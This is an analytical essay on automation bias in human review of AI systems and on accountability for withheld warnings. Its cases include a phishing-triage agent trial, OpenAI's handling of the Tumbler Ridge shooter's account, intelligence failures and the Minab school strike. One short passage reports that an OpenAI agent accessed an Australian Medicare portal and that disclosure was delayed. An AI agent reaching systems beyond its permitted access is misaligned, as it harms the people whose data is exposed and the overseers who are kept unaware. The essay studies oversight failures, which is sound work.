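The closest test of recent AI with security professionals is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which a Microsoft employee tested a Microsoft agent with 167 outside security analysts. The agent sorts emails that staff have reported as possible phishing (attempts to steal passwords or install malware).

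Each analyst judged 25 real emails. One group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short reason, and Bono told them how often such verdicts were correct. A third group got the emails in the agent's preferred order but didn't know that an AI was involved. The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue, one malicious email that the agent supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it supposedly flagged. Analysts earned more for being accurate and quick.

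| Email | Analysts right with AI | Analysts right without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent flagged it | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but the agent cleared it | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, and the agent cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, but the agent flagged it | 46% | 52% |

The differences in the top and bottom rows could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. When the agent cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked alone.

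Part of this gap may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with AI always saw the wrongly cleared email among the last twenty, when they may have been tired, while those without AI could see it at any point. But tiredness from reviewing 25 emails seems unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

The analysts had good reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and that was true of the emails in the queue. Analysts without AI wrongly called about a third of the harmless emails malicious, so the agent's verdicts improved overall accuracy for the analysts who saw them, but also made them miss more attacks. The flight simulator produced the same pattern.

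Bono concludes that people needn't review the emails the agent clears, because they will mostly agree with it. The product already closed such emails unseen. The trial's results make this look less safe. If 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent misses 20, which is close to what Microsoft measured internally on large samples, analysts would confirm 88% of the 80 it flags, or about 70. If they also reviewed the emails it cleared, they would catch 54% of the other 20. Closing those emails unseen therefore lets through about 11 of the 100 malicious emails that even a distracted and deferential reviewer would have stopped.

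Review also produces false alarms. In a batch of 20 cleared emails, one of them malicious, analysts would catch the attack about half the time and wrongly flag nearly three harmless emails. The trial's scoring counts a malicious email as four points and a harmless one as one, so skipping the review scores slightly better. A hospital that would lose its patient records to one successful phishing email might reasonably give malicious emails more weight.

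Bono's headline result is 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute of an analyst's time, assuming that nobody reviews cleared emails and that the agent makes no mistakes. The figure falls to 3.1 with a less accurate agent and more malicious email.

### What working SOCs have measured

*LLMs in the SOC* (2025) followed 45 analysts for ten months and examined the 3,090 queries they sent to a language model. Most were short requests to explain a command or improve writing. The analysts used the model to understand evidence and generally reached the verdict themselves. This is good evidence of how people use such a tool, but because the study measured queries and not decisions, it can't show whether an analyst who received a wrong explanation then closed an alert about a real attack.

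Surveys of opinion are similarly limited because they don't measure whether reviewers catch the machine's errors. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) notes that practitioners consistently regard AI as an aid to their work rather than a replacement for it. The phishing analysts could have said the same, since they always gave the final verdict.

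The university study by Banstola and colleagues comes closer to showing whether reviewers catch errors, because it recorded what analysts did with the AI companion's verdicts. Bono's trial gives slight reason to doubt that the companion was right every time it called an alert benign and the analysts agreed. In both studies, analysts seem to have questioned the AI more readily when it flagged a threat than when it called an alert benign.

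### Ben Green's objection

Government policies often allow an algorithm on condition that a person supervises it. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. If people can't supervise algorithms as the policies assume, the requirement reassures the public without fixing anything, and an agency can adopt a faulty tool that it might otherwise have had to reject. When the tool fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error, which puts her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

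This could easily happen at the clinic. A board member worries that the alert filter is untested. The contractor replies that an analyst reviews every alert the filter closes, and the board approves the filter. Nobody mentions that the analyst has 28.8 seconds for each alert or asks how many of the filter's mistakes she catches.

Defenders of oversight can argue that much of the evidence against reviewers comes from people with no reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that found none. Several of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. The few studies that did report bias in such experts found much less of it.

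This is a fair point about errors of commission, and the cadets' results support it. It applies less to attacks that the AI marks as harmless. Bono's analysts were professionals paid to do a familiar task, and the agent's errors still affected them greatly.

Imperfect review can still be useful. Bono's analysts caught more than half of the agent's misses. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated a SOC facing 73 attacks. With a person reviewing every alert, the SOC contained 32 of them, at a median of 28.7 minutes. When the AI could isolate machines and close alerts by itself, the SOC acted in 8.9 minutes but contained only 17, partly because the AI closed the alerts for some of the attacks. It also took two wrongful actions a day. The reviewers were simulated too, so the study can't show how well real ones would do.

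Whether human review helps depends on how well the person performs compared with the machine. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that a person working with an automated aid usually performs between the level of the person alone and that of the aid alone. If so, adding a reviewer improves a poor system but may make an excellent one worse. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people routinely prefer worse human decisions to better machine ones, including in courts, hospitals and armed forces. In his view, insisting on a human reviewer out of habit also harms people.

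Average accuracy may not show why a reviewer is useful. The analysts in Banstola's study often rejected the AI companion's verdict because they had information it lacked. Such a reviewer is worth keeping even if the AI is right more often than she is, provided she concentrates on cases where her information makes a difference.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the algorithm affects the public. He doesn't argue for removing people. His requirements are sensible for a SOC too. A contractor that relies on human review to make its filter safe should be able to say what share of the filter's errors the reviewers catch.

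### Do the usual remedies work?

An AI system's reasons for its advice don't reliably help reviewers spot bad advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. An analyst can check an impossible-traveller verdict more easily from a link to the travel booking, which opens in seconds, than from a fluent paragraph about the employee's travel habits. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* adds that users also need a reason to scrutinise the output, and that productivity targets can remove that reason. Bono's planted errors came with plausible explanations taken from the agent's verdicts on other emails, and these explanations may have made the errors more convincing.

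Confidence scores can help reviewers only if they track accuracy. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so although the cadets responded sensibly to the label, the "thoroughly tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. A vendor's "98% confident" label would presumably have a similar effect, whether or not anyone had checked it.

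Bono's analysts knew the agent's true error rate, but an average accuracy of 95% doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration that asks states to train the people who use military AI to resist automation bias. Training has some experimental support. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), a study of simulated flight crews by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Crews of two made as many errors of both kinds as people flying alone, which is discouraging for rules that rely on a second reviewer, unless that reviewer judges the case separately. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is another reason for caution about training, since a short course might turn people who know nothing about AI into people who know a little.

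Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice looks more promising. It reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but doesn't eliminate it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, then showed them an AI's estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the advice led the experts to change 29 wrong answers to right ones and 38 right answers to wrong ones. Under time pressure, they didn't give in to the advice more often, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did.

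The aircraft experiments also had people answer before seeing the advice, which may be one reason they followed bad advice fairly rarely. The phishing analysts saw the AI's verdict before making their own judgement. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a SOC could easily test whether answering first helps by hiding the AI's verdict until the analyst has entered her own. Analysts couldn't do this for every alert, so the SOC would have to choose a sample that included alerts the AI had cleared. Otherwise nobody would independently judge the attacks the AI missed.

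The simplest way to help reviewers catch more of an AI's errors may be to make it easier to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. If closing an alert takes one click and escalating it means writing a report, a tired analyst has a reason to accept the AI's suggestion to close it.

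The remaining remedy is to plant errors. Airport scanners already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. Planting errors might also help a SOC, though the evidence is indirect. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, and planted errors would make a good AI look less perfect. Bono used planted errors only to measure the analysts, so the trial doesn't show whether planting them regularly would make anyone more vigilant. Analysts might also learn to recognise the fakes.

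None of these remedies will help much if the organisation tells people to trust the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the problem to users, technical design and organisations. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Its automated identification failed, and established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. Training operators to be more sceptical wouldn't have changed that practice.

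### A trial that would settle it

The phishing trial was a single sitting of 25 emails, so it can't show how people review the AI's work after six months in which it has almost always been right. Attacks were also far more common in the trial than in a SOC's ordinary alerts. Of the participants in these experiments, the cadets most resemble intelligence officers, but their task of identifying an aircraft by its tail is very different from deciding whether troop movements mean war.

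A working SOC could measure how many of the AI's misses its analysts catch. Security staff would launch harmless test attacks and set the AI to call the resulting alerts benign, with a plausible reason. The SOC would then send these alerts to analysts, mixed with a random sample of real alerts the AI had cleared. For each alert, the SOC would randomly choose whether the analyst saw the AI's verdict immediately, saw it after entering her own, or never saw it. A supervisor who knew about the tests would stop them from disrupting anything.

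If analysts miss 46% of the planted attacks when they see the verdict immediately and 30% when they judge first, the SOC would need about 140 planted attacks in each of the three groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Ten analysts who each received one per shift would finish in 42 working days. In practice the test would take longer, because one analyst's answers tend to resemble each other. Since a reviewer who escalates everything would catch every attack, the SOC should also count the harmless alerts that each group escalated and the time they spent.

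The same SOC could test the effect of accountability by judging half of its analysts on how many planted attacks they catch and the other half on how many tickets they close. If the first half caught no more planted attacks than the second, Skitka's result from 2000 wouldn't apply to this kind of work, and managers would need another way to make reviewers careful.

A warning office could test whether its officers catch the software's errors by replaying old cases, since someone might act on a fake invasion planted in live reporting. The office would change names and places so that officers don't recognise the cases. Some cases should end in an attack and others without one. The software would rank one crucial report near the bottom. Half the officers would get the reports in that order, and the other half would get them in order of arrival. The office would then count how many officers in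 each group found the crucial report, how many would have issued a warning, and how many warned of attacks that never came.

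## Who answers for a warning that is withheld or delayed

A company's decision not to report a user to the police is as easy to miss as a wrongly closed alert, so nobody asks for an explanation. The decision is also usually right, because most people who set off a detector are harmless. A manager who never reported anyone could therefore go years without a visible mistake.

When someone attacks after a warning about them was withheld, investigators open that person's file. Because they know what happened next, the file looks full of warning signs. They seldom open the hundreds of similar files on people who did nothing, so they can't tell whether this one stood out at the time. A withheld warning therefore tends to get no scrutiny if no attack follows and a great deal if one does, and neither is a good way to find out whether withholding it was reasonable.

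### How likely a threat has to be

Decision theory offers a fairly simple test. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. A warning does harm only if the threat isn't real, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Silence does harm only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Warning is better when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

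which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the referral threshold, the level of risk at which an organisation should pass a warning to the police or another authority. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (All the figures are invented.) It flags 9 dangerous users and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. The share is this low, even though the detector clears 99.9% of harmless users, because so few users are dangerous.

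| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Chance that a flag is real | Users referred | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 0.9% | All 1,009 | 1 |
| 50 false alarms | 2% | 0.9% | None | 10 |

The detector is equally good in both rows. The company goes from referring everybody to referring nobody only because it judges the harm of a miss differently. The switch comes at a ratio of about 111, where nine misses are as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

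Human reviewers can improve on the 0.9%. If they dismiss 900 of the false flags and one of the real ones, 108 cases remain, and 8 of them (7.4%) are real. That is well above 2%, so even the company with the lower ratio should now refer all 108. But its reviewers have also dismissed a dangerous user, and nobody outside the company will find out unless he attacks someone.

The formula holds only if a warning always prevents the harm. If the police could stop only one attack in ten, a warning would save only a tenth of *M* on average. The company with the ratio of 1,000 would then have a threshold of about 1%, and it would refer nobody either.

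### Who owns the ratio

Engineers can estimate how many flags are real, and the police may be able to estimate how many attacks they could stop. Neither can measure how many innocent people the police should visit to prevent one killing, because that is a value judgement that somebody has to make. A manager who sets the ratio at 1,000 should be able to say plainly that she would accept up to 1,000 wrongful referrals to avoid missing one real threat.

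Few organisations write down such a ratio. They use words like "credible" and "imminent", which imply one without stating it. If nobody senior has explained what those words require, the reviewer on shift chooses the ratio, probably without noticing.

A chatbot company, unlike a legislature, also has no mandate from the town that one of its users might attack or from the harmless users it might report. This is a reason for a legislature to set the threshold for reporting, or at least to decide who may set it.

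### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an adult at the local secondary school before killing herself. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 and had not told the police.

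OpenAI accepts the outline of what happened, which its vice-president of global policy described in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but didn't tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

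Much of the rest is in dispute. The allegations below come from the lawsuits, and no court has tested them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* and Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) report them.

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's position |
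|---|---|---|
| What did the staff think? | Reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police | The case didn't meet the threshold for referral |
| Who decided? | Leaders vetoed the recommendation, and the decision was in the hands of Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer | Lehane wasn't involved, and the investigators don't report to him |
| Why? | To protect the company's reputation | It is "completely untrue" that the people deciding don't prioritise safety |
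| Would a warning have worked? | One call to the police could have prevented the shooting | None of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school |

The plaintiffs' account of the staff review and OpenAI's account could both be true. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026), the province alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk, and that leaders answered that the case fell short of a higher standard, "credible and imminent". Someone can be a credible danger without planning to attack soon, and this attack was eight months away. OpenAI may therefore have applied its rule correctly and still have been wrong to keep quiet. If so, the person with most to explain is whoever wrote the rule. (The three imaginary reviewers who failed to refer a threat also split over whether it was credible or imminent.)

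Requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense when there will be another chance to warn. A therapist who sees a patient every week, for example, can wait for a clearer sign. OpenAI closed the account, so it could no longer see what the user was doing unless it noticed her coming back, and it didn't notice. Its lawyers say she averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. If those figures cover both accounts, she kept using ChatGPT heavily for months after the ban.

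The messages didn't mention the school, which helps to show that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. But this is weaker evidence for OpenAI than it looks, because a referral doesn't require anyone to know the target, and OpenAI no longer holds that it should.

### A lower threshold and an apology

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She added that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

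OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the current procedure. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff assess it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It has kept the words "imminent" and "credible" but changed what counts as evidence for them. It doesn't give a probability or state how it weighs missed threats against false alarms, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how far the threshold has fallen.

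O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the shooting and traced the work on the new criteria back "several months". If OpenAI had adopted them before 10 February, someone could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned. Her letter doesn't mention anyone doing this. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that, a week after her letter, the AI minister asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year. When an organisation changes its threshold for warning, some earlier decisions not to warn become mistakes it can still correct, but only if someone is responsible for reviewing them.

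Canadian ministers had already met with OpenAI and left disappointed. The justice minister threatened new legislation unless it changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a public letter for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient" for the harm to the families (The Next Web, 2026). By apologising, Altman accepted some moral accountability on the company's behalf, but he didn't end the dispute over who made the decision in June 2025, or why.

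### The lawsuits so far

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and teachers, students and a principal filed more on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school district sued on 21 September, naming Altman as a defendant. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, making a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They want damages, including the cost of a new school, and a court order requiring changes. By November, 41 suits were before one federal judge in San Francisco, Jacqueline Scott Corley.

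OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. California's courts have long held that psychotherapists may have a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens, and one plaintiff, whose wife died in the shooting, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty. In a filing on 18 November, OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI also argues that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games.

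That last argument addresses what ChatGPT told the shooter, so it fits some of the claims better than others. The complaint about the missing phone call concerns what OpenAI's staff did after reading the conversations. A company's free-speech right to publish a chatbot's words does not necessarily include a right to ignore what it learns from them. Even so, under general principles of liability, OpenAI may have had no legal duty to act on what it knew.

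OpenAI has also asked for the case to move to British Columbia. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province wants it to stay in the United States because the chat logs and the records of the internal review are there.

In the most important ruling so far, on 3 December, Corley refused to keep most of the conversations sealed, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had argued that publication might harm the Canadian police investigation, but no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, and the police took no position in her court. She also rejected arguments based on an American law on stored communications and on privacy in British Columbia. She allowed OpenAI to black out instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and told the parties to negotiate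 over the complete logs. A hearing on moving the case was due on 17 December. By early December no court had decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

Other routes to an explanation have been slow. OpenAI refused provincial officials' request to see the conversations. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to produce documents, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. The police obtained data from the company after the shooting but said in a March court filing that they weren't investigating OpenAI, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). OpenAI is entitled to contest these demands, but ten months after the shooting the parties were still arguing about who was entitled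 to an explanation.

### The case against reporting more people

The lawsuits focus on the one user whom OpenAI should have reported, but a lower threshold would also affect many users who had done nothing wrong. O'Leary mentions hundreds of millions of users. If there were 500 million, the hypothetical detector would wrongly flag about 500,000 of them.

A false alarm could seriously harm some of the people reported to the police. OpenAI has said that referring people too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. The quotation appears in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, so it wasn't selected to favor OpenAI. Some outcomes could be worse than distress. Armed police sometimes make a mental health crisis much worse, and in a country where the police pursue dissidents,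 the same referral rule could send them after someone for an angry joke.

People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it. Some would lose a place to talk about violent thoughts they never meant to act on, and the few who did mean to act could move to an unmonitored service. Many users already object to human review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users who allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because outside contractors read conversations without users' consent. OpenAI also faces lawsuits for passing on too little information.

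Police time is also limited. An officer can look into every report if chatbot companies send her force ten a month, but not if they send ten thousand. With that many reports, a correct warning is less likely to prevent anything, so *M* counts for less in the formula and the threshold should rise.

These are good reasons not to refer every flag, but they are less persuasive for the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025. Staff had already read the conversations, so much of the loss of privacy had happened, and OpenAI only had to decide whether to tell the police about one person. Tom's Hardware reports that the privacy policy in force outside Europe and the United States allowed OpenAI to share personal data with authorities to protect the public, but left the choice to the company. OpenAI therefore can't claim that privacy prevented it from calling the police, though it can argue that it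 had to apply the same standard to every similar case. An outsider would need to know how many similar cases there were to judge that argument.

### Ten to forty days

OpenAI was also slow to pass on a warning about its own software. In June 2026 one of its AI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

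The delay has two parts, and different people may have to explain them. The first is the period before August, when OpenAI's monitoring had not brought the access to anyone's attention. The second began when OpenAI found out in August. The government did not know for at least ten more days, and possibly as many as forty, depending on when in August that was. Uncertainty about whether the event was real is a good excuse for the first part but not for the second, because once an organisation knows that something has happened, *p* is close to 1, which is above any threshold. The organisation may still need time to work out what the agent did, but it can say that it is still investigating.

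### Warnings discounted before 7 October 2023

An intelligence service's usual problem is that people receive its warnings but don't believe them. Australia's government had the opposite problem in August.

At about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostage. The Israeli army published the results of its own investigations in February 2025, and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published a summary of its findings the following week.

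Shin Bet acknowledged that versions of Hamas's plan for a mass raid had reached it in 2018 and 2022, and that it had not treated the plan as a serious threat. Military intelligence also had the plan, under the name "Jericho Wall", and thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities. The army's investigators blamed a settled belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. More signs appeared the night before the attack, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Senior officers, among them the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, consulted by telephone before dawn and judged that no attack was imminent.

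The belief that Hamas was deterred made each new sign look less alarming than it was. An officer who starts with a very low estimate of the probability of an attack can see several unusual signs in one night and still conclude that an attack is unlikely. That reasoning is correct if the starting estimate is sound, but this estimate rested on an assumption that nobody had tested for years.

A low probability needn't have meant doing nothing, however, because the threshold for each response depends on how much harm it does if the alarm is false. Suppose a miss is four times as bad as calling up the reserves for nothing, and 999 times as bad as needlessly waking the soldiers on the border. (These ratios are invented too.) The threshold is then 20% for mobilising and 0.1% for waking the soldiers. An officer who put the chance of an attack at 2% would be right not to mobilise but badly wrong to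 leave the soldiers asleep. "Is an attack imminent?" is a poor question for the officer to ask, because a "no" seems to settle every response at once. OpenAI could have graded its responses in a similar way in June 2025, since watching closely for a second account would have done far less harm than sending police to someone's home.

The people who had misjudged the warning bore consequences much sooner than the political leader they reported to. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, resigned in 2024, and Halevi announced his resignation in January 2025. Both accepted responsibility for the failure. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, stayed in office, and for more than two years after the attack his government set up no state commission of inquiry like the one that investigated the failure of 1973.

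### Blame that swings

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that warning more readily after a missed attack is often the wrong lesson, because agencies keep swinging from one kind of error to the other. They call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed American intelligence for missing the connections between pieces of evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for seeing connections that weren't there when the 2003 invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction.

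The invented detector shows why the swinging achieves so little. Moving the ratio from 50 to 1,000 cuts missed users from ten to one but raises false alarms from none to 1,000, and moving it back does the reverse. Neither change makes anyone better at telling dangerous users from harmless ones, which is the only way to reduce both kinds of error together. An agency that only moves its threshold in response to its latest scandal can therefore look as if it is reforming.

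Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to separate judgements of probability from judgements of value. An analyst should estimate how likely an attack is, and a political leader should decide how likely it must be to justify acting. If the analyst fears blame for another miss, she may report a 5% chance as 20% to be safe. The leader then applies a threshold to her figure without knowing that she has already built her own caution into it, and neither of them can properly be held to account for the result. Tetlock and Mellers propose scoring analysts' estimates for accuracy over many questions, so that leaders of different parties can judge the estimates without having to agree about policy.

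It is hard to judge whether a warning was right when acting on it prevents the attack it predicted. If the police visit a user and he never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the visit stopped him or he was harmless anyway. An agency that counts every such case as a false alarm will underrate its warnings.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

Forecasters can be accountable for how they think or for whether they turn out to be right. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament in which Tetlock, Mellers and others tested the difference. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups. One group had to justify its reasoning (**process accountability**), one answered for its accuracy (**outcome accountability**), one answered for both, and a control group answered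 for neither.

The accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Those judged by their results made better forecasts than those who had to justify their reasoning, and the gap widened over time. Earlier research had mostly found that judging people by results makes them defensive and careless. But forecasters who had to justify their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, and people who read their explanations made more accurate forecasts themselves. Forecasters held to both standards were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and better at sharing knowledge than those judged only on results.

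The result is strong for the kind of work it covered, because the sample was large and the assignment was random. The forecasters answered many questions and soon learned most of the outcomes. Someone who reviews flagged chats gets very little such feedback. If 0.9% of flags are real, a reviewer who handles 100 of them will see about one dangerous user and may never learn which one it was, so judging her by that single case would mostly measure luck.

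It makes more sense to hold an officer to account for her reasoning in each case, and whoever runs the programme to account for its results over thousands of cases. An officer who gave an invasion a 20% chance wasn't necessarily wrong, whether or not it happened. But if invasions followed half of her office's 20% forecasts, the head of the office would have to explain why.

### A duty to warn

In 2015 the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*. If an American intelligence agency acquires "credible and specific" information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone, the directive requires it to warn the intended victim or those responsible for protecting the victim. The duty extends to foreigners as well as Americans, and to threats against places as well as people.

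The directive lets an agency waive the duty to warn if, for example, the victim already knows of the threat or a warning could unduly endanger American personnel or intelligence sources. An agency may also waive the duty because of the victim's own conduct, such as being a terrorist or taking part in an armed conflict. A designated senior officer must review a proposed waiver, and the agency must record its reasons.

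This arrangement deals quite well with the problem that a decision not to warn leaves no record. An officer who wants to withhold a warning has to get a particular person's agreement, and an inspector can later ask that person why they gave it. OpenAI's published procedure doesn't name anyone in an equivalent position. But the directive's threshold is still defined only in words, and "credible and specific" leaves as much to the reader's judgment as "credible and imminent". A rule that requires specific information would probably not have covered a ChatGPT user who never mentioned a target.

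Passing on a warning also moves some accountability to whoever receives it. On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow publicly warned that extremists planned to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid them for 48 hours. American officials later said they had shared the information with the Russian authorities under the duty-to-warn policy. Vladimir Putin dismissed such Western statements as blackmail. On 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall just outside the city. The American agencies could show what they had passed on and when, so the Russian authorities had to explain what they had done with it.

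The directive has two large gaps. It applies only once somebody recognises that information points to a threat, so it does not cover a report that software has ranked too low for any officer to read. The records it requires are also usually secret. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, asked American agencies for any records on whether they had known of a threat to him and had a duty to warn him. The agencies refused to confirm or deny that such records existed, and in 2021 a federal appeals court upheld their refusal.

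## The Minab school strike and the division of blame

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at a site in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The US military listed the site as a naval facility. The analyst recorded the changes in a system that didn't connect to the military's main target database, so the warning didn't reach anyone who could act on it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the site, which had become an elementary school.

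The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Other counts are higher. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, gives 168 dead. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* cites the Iranian authorities for 175 dead, 168 of them schoolgirls, and 95 injured. The higher counts should be treated with some care because 168 is the total death toll in one account but only the number of schoolgirls killed in the other.

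### The unpublished report

The Pentagon began investigating in March. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), officials involved told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon still hadn't released it by late November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources as saying that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to wait until after the elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

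A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days needn't start while the Pentagon says it is still investigating, which weakens the deadline.

Most of what follows therefore rests on officials who took part in the investigation and wouldn't give their names. They were in a position to know, but outsiders can't check their evidence or motives. Many other outlets repeat the same account, so their stories don't count as separate confirmation. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, disputes the account.

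A few facts have better support. Anyone can buy satellite images of the site. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified missile fragments found there as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.

### From naval base to target

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

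The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. Those images would date from about 2019, when the sports pitch was already there. Their age therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless they were much worse than the commercial images. Correcting the record also required someone to look at the images and ask what the building was.

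The record was harder to change than it should have been because the main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the entry.

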